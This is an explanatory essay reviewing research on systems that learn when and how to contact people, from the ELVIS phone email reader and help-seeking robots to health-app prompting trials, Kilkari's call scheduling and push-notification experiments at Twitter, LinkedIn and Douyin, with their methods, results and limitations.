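ELVIS was a program that read people their email over the phone. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2011; first published in 2000) gave it three choices to make. It could lead the conversation by asking for one detail at a time, or let callers say what they wanted in their own words. When several messages matched a request, it could read the first one, only list them, or list them and tell the caller what to say to hear each one. To summarize an inbox,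 it could give the sender and subject of every message, give whichever of the two was more informative, or ask the caller which she preferred.

At first ELVIS chose at random. Seventy-three people made three calls each, 219 in all, to carry out set tasks such as finding out where a meeting was. After each call they answered survey questions, such as whether ELVIS had understood them and whether they would use it regularly.

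Walker then applied *reinforcement learning*, in which a program comes to favour the actions that have led to higher rewards. The reward was an estimate of each caller's satisfaction, from a formula that Walker fitted to the survey answers:

reward = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

Completion is whether the caller thought she had finished the task, and recognition is how well ELVIS understood her speech. Interruptions are how often she talked over it, and rejections are how often it told her it hadn't understood. All four are on a common scale, so the weights show that recognition mattered most. Rejections may have a positive weight because, at a given level of recognition, callers prefer a program that says it didn't understand to one that acts on a misheard request. The formula accounted for only 39% of the variation in satisfaction.

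The reward arrived at the end of a call, while ELVIS made its choices earlier. To connect the two, the algorithm worked backwards with this rule:

U(a, s) = Σ M(s′ | s, a) × max U(a′, s′)

U(a, s) is the value of choice a at point s in the call. M is how often that choice led to the next point s′ in the recorded calls, and the last term is the value of the best choice available at s′. The value of an early choice is thus the average value of the points it leads to, if ELVIS makes the best choices from then on.

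ELVIS learned to lead the conversation and to read the first matching message immediately. For most of the call, it learned to summarise messages by sender or subject, whichever was more informative. Six new callers then made 18 calls to a version with these choices fixed. Their satisfaction averaged 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40, compared with 27.5 in the training calls. If the learned choices had made no difference, a gap this large would occur about one time in twenty. The new calls were also almost a minute longer.

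The comparison overstates the benefit of learning, because its baseline is a program that chooses at random, which nobody would release. During training, satisfaction already averaged 28.9 among callers who happened to get the version that led the conversation, and earlier research had recommended that version for the speech recognition of the time. Callers who could speak freely finished sooner, in 296 seconds instead of 339, but ELVIS understood them less well and their satisfaction averaged 25.0. If Walker had rewarded short calls, ELVIS might well have learned to let callers speak freely.

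*Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies* (Walker, Fromer and Narayanan, 1998), an earlier paper on ELVIS, gives an idea of how much evidence such learning takes. About 50 calls were enough to show who should lead, but 124 calls did not fully settle how to summarise. ELVIS could collect that many because it learned one set of choices for everybody, whereas an assistant learning from Maya alone would need months to collect as many. Walker and colleagues also note that their callers were new to the system and that people's preferences might change with experience.

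### Plain words or technical ones

A program can also learn about one person within a single conversation. *Adaptive Generation in Dialogue Systems Using Dynamic User Modeling* (Janarthanam and Lemon, 2014) describes a system that talked people through setting up home broadband. It could refer to each of 13 parts by a technical name, such as "broadband filter", or by a description, such as "small white box". Descriptions suit beginners but make instructions longer than necessary for people who know the terms.

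The system began each conversation with no information about the user. If she asked what a broadband filter was, it recorded that she didn't know the term, and if she followed the instruction correctly, it recorded that she did. It also learned which terms users tend to know or not know together, so if someone asked about the Ethernet cable, it then described the Ethernet socket and light instead of naming them. Early in a conversation, it used technical names partly to find out whether the user knew them, which risked briefly confusing a beginner.

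The system needed about 5,000 conversations to learn which kind of name to use for each part, far too many to hold with people. Janarthanam and Lemon therefore trained it on simulated users, whose behaviour they based on 12 recorded conversations and tests of what 17 people knew. They rewarded the system according to the share of parts for which it chose the kind of name that suited what the user knew at the start.

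The 12 conversations also indicate how much a system can infer when a user doesn't ask about a word. For harder terms, people who didn't know the word asked about it 85% of the time, and people who knew it asked 6% of the time. For easier terms, the figures were 15% and 2%. If the system starts with a 50% estimate that a user knows a word, and she doesn't ask about it, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to 86% for a harder term but only to 54% for an easier one, because most people who didn't know an easier term didn't ask about it either.

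The test with real users involved 38 students, but the records of two were unusable. Seventeen used a system that followed a simple rule: give the technical name of each part until the user asks about it, then switch to a description. The other 19 used the system that had learned.

| | Simple rule | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Names that suited the user | 64% | 85% |
| Connections made correctly | 84.7% | 99.5% |
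| Length of conversation | 7.9 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| Average rating, from 1 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.35 |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant, but the difference in ratings was not. Each student had used only one of the systems, so they had nothing to compare it with. The cables on the table clearly showed an improvement that a system learning only from ratings could easily have missed.

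A hidden human operator interpreted the students' speech, so the experiment left out the misunderstandings that mattered most to ELVIS's callers. In simulation, the learned system chose suitable names 80% of the time, about as often as a hand-written program that knew all five types of user and ruled them out one by one (78%). When Janarthanam and Lemon gave this program only the three types that the learned system had trained on, its score fell to 67%. Learning therefore helped mainly with users unlike those in the training data.

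Users also learned technical names during the recorded conversations, with a 55% chance of learning a name after hearing it once. The system's reward did not account for this, so the system might keep describing a part whose name the user had just learned.

### Whether people did what the system meant

A system that gives instructions can learn from what people do next. Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021), in *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, studied this in a game where two players collect matching cards in a landscape of houses, trees and ponds. The system had access to the whole landscape, while its human partner saw only what was in front of her. The system planned a route for her and described it in words. After each instruction, she answered two yes-or-no questions: whether she had followed every part and found it correct, and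 whether it was well written.

If she answered no to either question, the system stored the instruction as a bad description of its planned route. If she answered yes to both, it stored the instruction as a good description of the route she took, even if it wasn't the planned one. For example, "get the red card on your left" may have sent her to the wrong red card, but it still describes how to reach the card she picked up.

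Learning from bad examples was harder. Training lowers the probability that the system will write a bad instruction again. Under the usual formula, lowering it further always improves the score, without limit, so a few bad examples can outweigh all the others. Kojima and colleagues solved this by weighting each bad example by its current probability divided by its probability when the system wrote it, so an instruction that has become a tenth as likely counts a tenth as much.

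Kojima and colleagues first trained the system on 360 games between people, then retrained it after each of 14 rounds of about 100 games. The share of instructions that people carried out as planned rose from 44.7% to 79.3%. To test whether players had simply got better at the game, the researchers brought back the original system in the last round without telling players which system they had. It scored 45.1%, about the same as in the first round, which rules out practice as the explanation.

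But the instructions also became shorter and used fewer different words. Of 100 faulty instructions from the first round, 8 left out something the player needed, such as a landmark, compared with 26 of 100 from the last round. Faulty instructions had become much rarer by then, so these omissions rose only from about 5% to 7% of all instructions. Kojima and colleagues suggest two causes. The system trained more and more on its own sentences, which reinforced its habits, and players may have made up for missing details by looking around until they found the card, which counted as a success for the instruction. Maya could likewise make up for a vague message by searching her inbox for the missing flight number, and the assistant would learn that the message was fine.

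When Kojima and colleagues removed the two questions and had the system learn only from where players went, players completed about as many tasks but less often said that the instructions had been correct. The system could learn which instructions worked from behaviour alone, but the answers added some information about how players experienced following them.

Doshi and Roy's *Learning User Models with Limited Reinforcement* describes a robotic wheelchair that learns its user's preferences by asking questions before it makes a mistake. It takes spoken commands that it may mishear, so it has to learn how much its user minds extra questions compared with a trip to the wrong room. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the wheelchair would have to go to the wrong room to find out. Users could score its actions instead, but people in the lab found it hard to choose numbers that produced the behaviour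 they wanted. The wheelchair therefore asks for advice. It tells the user that she "may" or "definitely" wants to go to the printer, depending on how sure it is, and asks whether to set off. A user who says no to "may" but yes to "definitely" would rather answer a question than risk a mistake.

### Who will help, and when

Robots often need help from people who have their own work to do. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) studied this in an online game set in an office. Players went from room to room repairing computers, usually under time pressure, while a mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. They could lead it there, click "Can't Help" or ignore it. In the first study, 140 players received 1,260 requests. They helped properly with 29%, declined 21% and ignored 45%.

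Nanavati and colleagues used these responses to fit a formula for the probability that a player helps:

P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), where f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bq

Here h is the player's general helpfulness, which the robot can't see and is 0 for an average person. Busyness, b, is the time the player needs to reach her next task divided by the time she has, and q is the share of the last five meetings at which the robot asked her for something. Since b multiplies q, frequent requests put off busy people but make no difference to people with time to spare. The table shows the formula's results for three players, assuming the robot asked at two of the last five meetings. The helpful and unhelpful players are one standard deviation above and below the average, and "busy" means having barely enough time for the next task.

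| Player | Chance of helping when free | Chance of helping when busy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 92% | 32% |
| Average | 49% | 4% |
| Unhelpful | 8% | 0.4% |

After each request, the robot updates its belief about h by Bayes' rule. Suppose it assigns a player equal probabilities of being helpful and unhelpful, and she refuses. The probability that she is helpful falls from 50% to 8% if she was free, but only to 40% if she was busy, because even helpful people usually refuse when they are busy. A robot that ignored busyness would give up on many people who had refused only because they were busy.

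Nanavati and colleagues also deliberately slowed the update. Their formula predicted players' responses wrongly 22% of the time, partly because it left out some of people's reasons for helping, such as whether the room was on their way. The robot therefore moves very high and very low probabilities towards the middle before applying Bayes' rule, so that it doesn't judge someone too heavily on one refusal. If 92% became 80% and 8% became 20%, the refusal by a player who was free would lower the robot's belief to 20% instead of 8%.

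In a second study, 100 players each met two robots. One used the full formula, while the other ignored either both busyness and past requests, or differences between people. The robots earned one point for each correct room and lost 0.2 points for each request.

| Robot takes account of | Correct rooms | Requests | Not helped | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4.29 | 7.76 | 3.93 | 2.74 |
| Busyness and past requests only | 3.80 | 9.64 | 6.38 | 1.87 |
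| General helpfulness only | 3.88 | 10.40 | 6.92 | 1.80 |

The full formula earned about one and a half times as many points. The differences in correct rooms could have been due to chance, so the firmest result is that the robot made fewer useless requests. One player noticed that it "stayed away after telling it no".

The method has an unfair side effect, because a robot that learns who is helpful will keep asking the same people. Nanavati and colleagues point out that women could end up with most of the requests, since people tend to expect more help from them. They suggest penalising the robot for asking the same person repeatedly. An office assistant that learned how reliably Maya replies could send her all the questions her colleagues ignore.

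### How a refusal changes the cost of asking

MICoBot is a robot system that shares household jobs with a person and negotiates over who does what. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, have it compare the cost of doing each step itself with the cost of asking. For the robot, the cost is the time it expects to take, including time lost to failed attempts. For the person, it is

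cost of asking = α × t / p

where t is how long the step would take her, α is how much more her time matters than the robot's, and p is the estimated chance that she will agree. In the trials with people, α was 10.

Suppose a step would take her 6 seconds and the robot 200. If she is certain to agree, the cost of asking is 10 × 6 = 60, so the robot asks. If the probability p that she agrees falls to 0.25, the cost of asking is four times as high, at 240, so the robot tries the step itself. The two options have equal costs when p is 0.3.

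Dividing by p makes sense if every request has the same independent chance of success, because the robot would then need 1/p requests on average to get a yes, which is four when p is 0.25. But the formula then counts the full effort of the step for each request, although refusing takes a person only a moment. It also has no term for the annoyance of being asked repeatedly.

The figure of 0.25 comes from a simulation in which Yu and colleagues programmed a simulated person to refuse the robot's first request and accept the second. At first the robot planned to have her do all five steps of opening a package and pouring out its contents. After she refused, it took over three of the steps, but it still had to ask her to cut the package open because it couldn't do that itself.

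MICoBot uses a language model, rather than Bayes' rule, to estimate p from how willing the person seems in the conversation so far. Even a "thank you" raises the estimate. Yu and colleagues compared 33 of these estimates with the share of requests that the person had accepted up to that point, and the average error was 0.11. This is a weak test, because a program that only counted acceptances would have scored perfectly. A better test would compare each estimate with the person's next answer.

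Eighteen people took part in the physical trial, six on each of three jobs: opening a package and pouring it into a bowl, assembling a toy car, and packing a gift box. They sat on a couch, where they could do their own work. Each person did their assigned job once with MICoBot and once with a robot whose decisions came from a language model alone.

| | MICoBot | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
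| Jobs finished | 14 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| Share of steps done by the person | 40% | 18% |
| Requests for help per job | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| People who preferred it | 78% | 22% |

People preferred the robot that gave them more work, presumably because the job usually got done. But the trial is weak evidence on whether estimating p helps, because the language model failed mostly by assigning the robot steps it couldn't do, such as putting the lid on the box, while MICoBot had learned the robot's limits in simulation. When Yu and colleagues removed only the estimate of p from MICoBot and tested it on simulated people, it finished 50 of 80 jobs, compared with 51 for the full system.

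In one physical trial, the person refused two requests in a row, and the estimate of p dropped to 0.05, which made the penalty for asking twenty times what it would be at p = 1. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors. The person accepted the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 0.8. The person may have refused at first because they believed the robot could do the step itself, in which case the refusals weren't evidence of unhelpfulness. In another published exchange, the scissors weren't on the table, and a participant agreed to open the package after the robot offered to fetch them.

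Across the trials, people initially agreed to 55% of MICoBot's requests, and to 86% after it negotiated. Nobody tested whether just repeating the requests would have worked as well, so we don't know how much the explanations contributed. Still, an assistant could easily put the reason in its first message. If Maya knows that the airline will accept a seat change only from the passenger, she has less reason to ignore the question, and the assistant doesn't have to argue with her after a refusal.

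### When a supervisor's help is worth having

A person who is willing to help may not enable a robot to make more progress. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, therefore trained an exploring robot to predict how much progress it would make with its supervisor's help and how much it would make alone. The supervisor watches from a distance and helps by marking points on a map for the robot to head towards.

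The robot learned from records of 134 simulated missions. It earned 1 for each moment it explored new ground and lost 1 for each moment it didn't. A request that led to help and then to progress earned at least 6, and one that led to help without progress lost 1. If nobody responded, the robot earned 1 if it stayed stuck, since it had been right to ask, and lost 1 if it got going by itself. The supervisor's silence was ambiguous, so this scheme never counted it as a judgement on the request. This works because the robot can detect whether it needed help, which Maya's assistant often can't do.

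Jiang and colleagues built simulated supervisors from the records of 27 people to compare novices with experts. The table compares the learned requests with a fixed rule, under which the robot asked for help when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

| Simulated supervisor | Requests | Area explored | Time to recover | Area per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
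| Expert | Fixed rule | 199 m² | 71 s | 8 m² |
| Expert | Learned | 232 m² | 29 s | 21 m² |
| Novice | Fixed rule | 190 m² | 101 s | 5 m² |
| Novice | Learned | 217 m² | 41 s | 17 m² |

Novices and experts both benefited, with novices saving more recovery time and experts gaining slightly more area. A team with a novice supervisor and learned requests explored more ground than a team with an expert and the fixed rule, so choosing the right moments to ask made up for the supervisor's inexperience. However, these supervisors always responded immediately, which real supervisors don't always do.

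In simulation, Jiang and colleagues replayed each of 40 moments twice, once with help and once without, and the robot explored 7.7 m² more with help. The same moment cannot be replayed with people, so a random holdout can estimate such an effect only as an average over many different moments.

In a physical study, 20 people supervised a four-legged robot outdoors while also checking the objects it had detected. Each did three ten-minute sessions.

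| | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Workload was highest when the robot never asked, because people then had to keep watching it. A well-timed message can therefore save people attention, even though it also takes some. Participants' trust in the robot and their opinion of the requests' usefulness hardly differed between conditions. Most participants were novices, so the result for experts comes only from simulation. The robot had stopped learning before the study began, so it did not adapt to any of the 20 participants.

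### What counted as success

The systems pursued different goals, and each goal left something out.

| Study | What the system tried to achieve | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | Satisfied callers, as estimated from the call | Length of the call |
| Janarthanam and Lemon | Names that suit what the user knew at the start | What she has learned since |
| Kojima and colleagues | Instructions that people follow as planned and call correct | Effort spent filling in gaps |
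| Nanavati and colleagues | Correct rooms, with few requests | How the work is shared out |
| Yu and colleagues | A finished job, with little human time | Annoyance at being asked |
| Jiang and colleagues | New ground explored | The supervisor's other work |

None of these goals accounts for whether people wanted to hear from the system at all. Callers had phoned ELVIS themselves, and everyone else had signed up for an experiment. The office game came closest to sending people unrequested messages, and its players ignored almost half of the requests even though they were paid to take part.

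A small sample can be enough to detect a large effect. If MICoBot's 18 participants were typical, its true success rate is probably between 55% and 91%, and that of the language model alone between 13% and 51%. These ranges don't overlap, so MICoBot was almost certainly better at these jobs, but its advantage could be anywhere from modest to very large. We can learn even less about ELVIS from six callers. Kojima and colleagues had more than 27,000 instructions, so they could measure their system's progress far more precisely.

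The participants also used these systems for at most about an hour, which is too short to show whether people tire of requests or change their habits. Changing an everyday message probably has a much smaller effect than making a robot account for its own limits. If a new wording raised the share of people who reply from 30% to 35%, an experiment would need about 1,400 people for each wording to have a good chance of detecting the increase.

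## Field trials of learning when to make contact

Everyday messages have small effects. To detect them, health researchers often repeat the experiment each time an app could send a message, while companies randomly divide very large numbers of users into groups. Both kinds of trial have shown that systems can learn when to make contact. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from learning about each individual, since a simple rule for everyone, such as calling in the evening, might work as well or better.

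### Randomising each decision

Unlike an ordinary randomised trial, which randomly assigns each person to get the treatment or not once, a *micro-randomised trial* randomises whether to send a message at every moment when the system could send one. If Maya joined a trial with five such moments a day for six weeks, there would be 210 random decisions about whether to message her. Because the messages would be sent at random, her workload, her mood and the weather would on average be the same at moments with and without a message. Any systematic difference in what she did next would be the effect of the message.

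HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking, used this design. According to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, the app decided whether to send a suggestion up to five times a day, about two and a half hours apart, at times the user had chosen. If sensor data indicated that the user was already walking, it sent nothing. An analysis has to exclude these moments, because otherwise the moments without a message would include many when people were already walking, and the suggestions would look less effective than they were.

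The design also needs a *proximal outcome*, a short-term result that researchers can use to judge a single prompt. HeartSteps counted the steps a person took in the 30 minutes after each decision about whether to send a suggestion. This window closed well before the next decision, so later suggestions could not affect the count. Weight loss after six weeks would not have worked as a proximal outcome, because everyone received a similar mixture of suggestions and silence, and researchers could not have told which suggestion had helped.

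*Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, the plan for a trial with heart patients, has the same limitation. The trial will compare steps in the 180 minutes after each decision, with and without a message. It will also track resting heart rate and total steps over the whole trial, but has no control group for these, so an improvement might come from the patients' recovery or better weather.

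A proximal outcome can also mislead. If a prompt at two o'clock leads Maya to take the walk she had planned for three, her step count over the next 30 minutes goes up even though she walks no further that day.

### An effect that faded

The first HeartSteps trial lasted six weeks and involved 44 adults. The app suggested either a walk or a way to break up a long period of sitting. When the app sent no suggestion, people took an average of 253 steps in the next half hour.

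| Suggestion | Extra steps, whole trial | Extra steps, at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind | 35 (14%) | 167 (66%) |
| Walking | 59 (24%) | 271 (107%) |
| Breaking up sitting | No detectable effect | – |

The average effect of 35 steps narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but the effect of walking suggestions met it. The overall effect started at 167 steps, so an average of 35 means it fell steeply. If it shrank by the same fraction every day, it halved about every six days and was down to about 16 steps by the middle of the trial. Habituation is a likely cause, though people may also have formed a habit of walking and needed the suggestions less.

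The trial's most useful lesson was that, for every user, the app should suggest walks and drop the suggestions about sitting. It could apply this rule without learning anything about individuals.

Other trials of such apps have had mixed results. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, a systematic review of apps that adjust their support to a person's circumstances, found four micro-randomised trials in which prompts increased steps soon afterwards and three in which they did not. The review also combined the results of four ordinary randomised trials, which compared people with and without such an app. People with an app took 534 more steps a day on average, but the plausible range was from 79 fewer to 1,147 more, so the true effect could be zero.

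A later version of HeartSteps used Thompson sampling to decide when to make a suggestion. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports early results from eight people, who first wore a tracker for a week without suggestions. Once the suggestions began, they took an average of 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision time than in that first week, and seven of the eight improved. This increase is not comparable with the average effect in the first trial, which was less than a third as large, because it includes any effect of the season or of having a new app. The pilot therefore cannot show how much the suggestions contributed, or how much the learning added to their effect.

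This version eventually had 91 users. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) examine whether the algorithm really adapted to them. For one user, it estimated almost from the start that suggestions helped. For another, it mostly estimated that suggestions helped at times of day when her step count had been steady over the past week, but not when it had varied. Both patterns look like personalisation, but chance can also produce them, because a few lucky results influence what the algorithm tries next.

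Ghosh and colleagues therefore run the algorithm in many simulated trials with users for whom the pattern does not exist. If similar patterns often appear anyway, the original one is poor evidence of learning.

### One person's data or everyone's

The same method has produced clearer results for Oralytics, an app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial of 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, 72 of whom provided usable data. Twice a day for 70 days, the app used a form of Thompson sampling to decide whether to send each person a prompt before their usual brushing time.

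The app had unusually good evidence because an electric toothbrush recorded how people brushed. The algorithm's reward was based on brushing measured in seconds, as *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* explains. But the next brushing session could not show a prompt's delayed effects. A prompt might improve brushing tonight but make the person less responsive next week. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward to represent these effects.

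Trella and colleagues checked what the algorithm had learned in 16 situations and highlighted three. In each, they compared its estimates with those from simulated trials in which prompts had no effect in that situation.

| Time | Average brushing in the past week | Share of decisions that led to a prompt | Opened the app the day before | What the algorithm estimated | Likely to be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
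| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | A prompt helps | No |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | A prompt doesn't help | No |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | A prompt helps | Yes |

The algorithm learned a set of rules about situations. It used a single model for all participants and updated it each Sunday with everyone's data, so two people in the same situation had the same chance of a prompt, even if they had responded very differently to earlier ones.

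Trella and colleagues also used the trial data to simulate a version that learned from each person separately. People brushed for an average of 69.4 seconds with separate models and 69.7 with the shared one. The difference is tiny compared with the two minutes that dentists recommend, and it almost disappeared among those who brushed least. But it suggests that 140 decisions per person were too few for individual learning to help. Trella and colleagues leave the trial's main question, whether the prompts improved brushing, to a separate analysis.

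Oralytics was also slow to apply what it had most recently learned to the least engaged participants. Each morning the system made a new 70-day schedule of prompts, but a phone collected it only when the participant opened the app. Someone who had stopped opening the app kept receiving prompts from an old schedule. However, this arrangement kept the trial running during server failures, two of which affected more than 20 participants.

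A system doesn't have to choose between one model for everyone and one for each person. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *reBandit*, describe an algorithm for an app to help young adults use less cannabis. It splits what it estimates about person i into two parts:

θᵢ = θ + uᵢ

Here θ is what people have in common and uᵢ is how person i differs. The algorithm keeps uᵢ close to zero and relies on everyone's data if people are much alike, but gives more weight to each person's own responses if they differ a lot. In simulations it did at least as well as the usual methods, and its advantage grew as the simulated users varied more. However, it aimed to increase people's engagement with the app, which may not reduce their cannabis use.

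### When to phone a household

The clearest field evidence on learning from other people comes from Kilkari, an Indian government programme that makes weekly calls with recorded health advice to more than ten million registered mothers. It normally calls at a random time and, if nobody answers, tries up to nine times over several days. In *Learning to Call*, Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues (2025) tested an algorithm that learns which of seven two-hour slots suits each woman.

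The algorithm treats the problem as a table with a row for each woman and a column for each slot. Each cell is the chance that she answers a call in that slot. The call records give noisy evidence about some of the cells, and the algorithm estimates the whole table, Ẑ, by minimising

Σ (M − Ẑ)² + λ‖Ẑ‖

M is the record of answered and missed calls, and the sum covers only the cells with a record. The second term, where ‖Ẑ‖ is the nuclear norm, favours tables that a few underlying patterns can describe. One pattern might be that some women can use the family phone only after work. If a woman's few answered calls fit this pattern, the algorithm can tentatively predict that evenings suit her before trying one. It also chooses call times somewhat at random, so that it keeps exploring.

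In the first three weeks, both groups of women received calls at random times. For the next two weeks, the algorithm chose the call times for 6,490 women, while the other 6,416 continued to receive calls at random times.

| Share of calls answered | First three weeks | Next two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's group | 47.0% | 46.3% |
| Random group | 46.5% | 44.8% |

The difference of 1.5 percentage points in the last two weeks was statistically significant. The algorithm group had started slightly ahead, so the gain was about one point. That is a small change for any one woman, but it adds up to many extra answered calls in a programme with millions of calls a week.

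Calling everyone in the evening might have achieved more than the algorithm did. Dasgupta and colleagues looked separately at women who answered some of their calls but not all. In the random group, these women answered 35.6% of calls overall and 41.2% of those between 18:45 and 20:45. In the algorithm's group, they answered 37.6% overall. On these figures, making every call in those two evening hours would have raised the answer rate by more than twice as much as the algorithm did. However, nobody tested this rule, and a programme of this size may not have enough phone lines to make all its calls in two hours. Dasgupta and colleagues consider it an advantage that their algorithm spread the calls fairly evenly over the day.

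There is still some evidence that the algorithm learned about individual women. In all seven slots, the women it had chosen for that slot answered more often than women called then by chance. After allowing for the earlier difference between the groups, the gain was about two or three points in four slots and close to zero in the other three, including the evening. The algorithm seems to have helped mainly by finding women who could answer at times when most others couldn't.

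Learning from each woman's record alone would not have worked. Dasgupta and colleagues used the random group's records to estimate how often women would have answered if Kilkari had called each one in the slot where she had answered most often before. The estimate was 43.6%, slightly worse than random calling. The women received about two calls a week, so after three weeks each had only about six calls on record, spread over seven slots. A choice based on so few calls should do about as well as chance, so the estimate may be somewhat low, but there is no sign of a benefit.

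Telephone surveys also have to learn when to make contact. The survey researcher James Wagner has run experiments that use the record of earlier calls to a household to schedule the next one. A short record can be useful if the system has data on how households tend to differ. Suppose that half of households answer 50% of afternoon calls and 10% of evening calls, while the other half do the opposite. Before the first call, either time has a 30% chance of success. After two missed afternoon calls, Bayes' rule gives a 76% probability that this is an evening household. The chance of an answer is now 41% in the evening and 19% in the afternoon. A system without data on other households would have evidence that afternoons are poor, but none about evenings.

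### When an answer is a poor sign

Kilkari's algorithm judged a call time by whether the woman picked up, and many notification systems also count an answer as a success. *Quick Question* (Ho, Balaji and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can go wrong. For five weeks, 30 people at an American university received short questions on their phones about their mood, the noise around them or simple arithmetic. They could answer with one tap, dismiss the question or ignore it.

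For 15 of the participants, a reinforcement learning system began learning on the first day, with a separate model for each person. The other 15 had a supervised learning system, which trains on past examples with known outcomes. It sent questions at random times for three weeks, used the results to learn when each person tended to answer, and then sent questions at those times.

| | Reinforcement learning, all five weeks | Supervised, three random weeks | Supervised, last two weeks |
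|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per person per week | 154 | 109 | 165 |
| Share of questions answered | 27% | 48% | 34% |
| Share dismissed | 3% | 5% | 6% |

Neither method was clearly better. The reinforcement learning system earned a higher average reward, but people varied so much that the difference could easily have been due to chance. The system's users rated the timing of questions 3.6 out of 5 in the first two weeks, while it was exploring, and 4.0 in the last. The other group's rating stayed at about 4.0 throughout.

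The reinforcement learning system sent far too many questions because of how it was rewarded. It received up to 1 for a quick answer, −0.1 for an ignored question and −5 for a dismissed one. If nobody ever dismissed a question, Horvitz's threshold would be 0.1 / 1.1, so the system could expect a net gain from sending one whenever the chance of a quick answer was above 9%. People ignored most questions but dismissed few, and by the last week the system was sending each person roughly 80 a day, of which they answered one in five. Six of its users complained about the number.

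People sometimes answered even when the moment was a bad one. When they were asked whether they were available, 27% of the replies in the reinforcement learning group and 46% in the supervised group were "no". Both systems counted these replies as successes.

One participant picked answers at random instead of dismissing questions. Ho and colleagues found that more than 90% of answers to factual questions were correct, so few people can have done this often. But neither system used correctness when learning, so random answers would have made either one more likely to send this person questions. Maya might similarly tap "keep the seat" just to clear the message from her screen, and the assistant would treat her tap as a sign that it had asked at a good time.

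The study did not compare either system with a fixed rule. For some users, both systems learned to send questions when the phone's screen was on, a rule that earlier researchers had written by hand. Other users had habits that no common rule would have covered. One participant often dismissed questions midway through the study, and the system sent fewer but sent questions again on two Sundays. The participant later confirmed being available only at weekends.

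### Push notifications and later visits

A company that counts only immediate responses has a reason to send every notification it can, because each one might get a response. Any harm appears later, when people start to ignore the notifications or turn them off. In 2022, researchers at Twitter and LinkedIn published tests of systems that took later responses into account.

Twitter's system, described in *Should I send this notification?*, divided users into six types according to how they had handled notifications. It also tracked each user's current streak, meaning how many notifications in a row she had opened or ignored. Past records showed that people were more likely to open a notification after a run of opened ones, and less likely after a run of ignored ones. The system estimated the chance that she would open the next one as

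p × (1 + κ(f − 1))

Here p is the usual prediction for this user and notification, f is the change that normally goes with her streak, and κ is the share of this change that the notifications themselves cause. Suppose people of her type open 40% fewer notifications after ignoring three in a row, so f is 0.6. If κ is 1, the ignored notifications cause the whole 40% reduction, so sending another bad one does more harm than if κ is 0.2, when they cause a reduction of only 8%. The researchers needed κ because the records could not show cause and effect. For example, someone who opens notifications only at weekends will have long streaks of both opened and ignored notifications, whatever Twitter sends her.

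The system then withheld a notification if sending it was likely to lose more opens later than it gained immediately. In a 33-day test, Twitter compared several versions of the system with its existing rule, which sent a notification if p was above a fixed threshold for that type of user.

| Version | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, same daily limit | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
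| Learned, κ = 0.2 | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| Learned, κ = 0.4 | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |
| Learned, κ = 0.6 | −12.7% | +14.7% | −0.22% |

The learned version with κ at 0.2 sent fewer notifications than the existing rule and had slightly more daily users. The other two learned versions lost users. Sending every notification produced the most daily users, so whether the best learned version was an improvement depends on how heavily one weighs interruptions. No version significantly changed how many people kept notifications on. The learned versions also had different daily limits on notifications, so κ may not explain all the differences between them.

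Some LinkedIn notifications can wait, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary. Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, trained a system to decide every few hours whether to send the next one in the queue. The system received a reward whenever the user visited LinkedIn, with later visits counting for less. To collect training data safely, LinkedIn sometimes replaced its existing rule's decision with a random one for a small share of users.

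Learning from such records doesn't guarantee an improvement. In a simulation, Yuan and colleagues trained 128 versions on the same data with different settings, and only 38 did better than the rule that had produced the data. The team therefore used past records to estimate how well each version intended for real use would do, then tested the best on users.

In a week-long test, the chosen version increased visits by 0.30% and sent 3.5% fewer notifications. People unfollowed notifications 4.4% less often, mostly because they received fewer. Unfollows per notification fell by only about 1%. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a week is also short for testing a system meant to improve long-term engagement.

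A more recent system, at Douyin, also decides when to reconsider. In *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared it with the company's existing method, which planned each user's notifications before the day began. Over 14 days, the new system increased the number of days on which people used the app by 0.28% and reduced the number of people who withdrew permission for notifications by 1.9%. Another system, which learned from data but checked at fixed intervals, did slightly worse than the existing method on both measures.

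Even the successful system had little effect on any one person. Someone who normally opens Douyin on 20 days a month would open it on one extra day about every 18 months.

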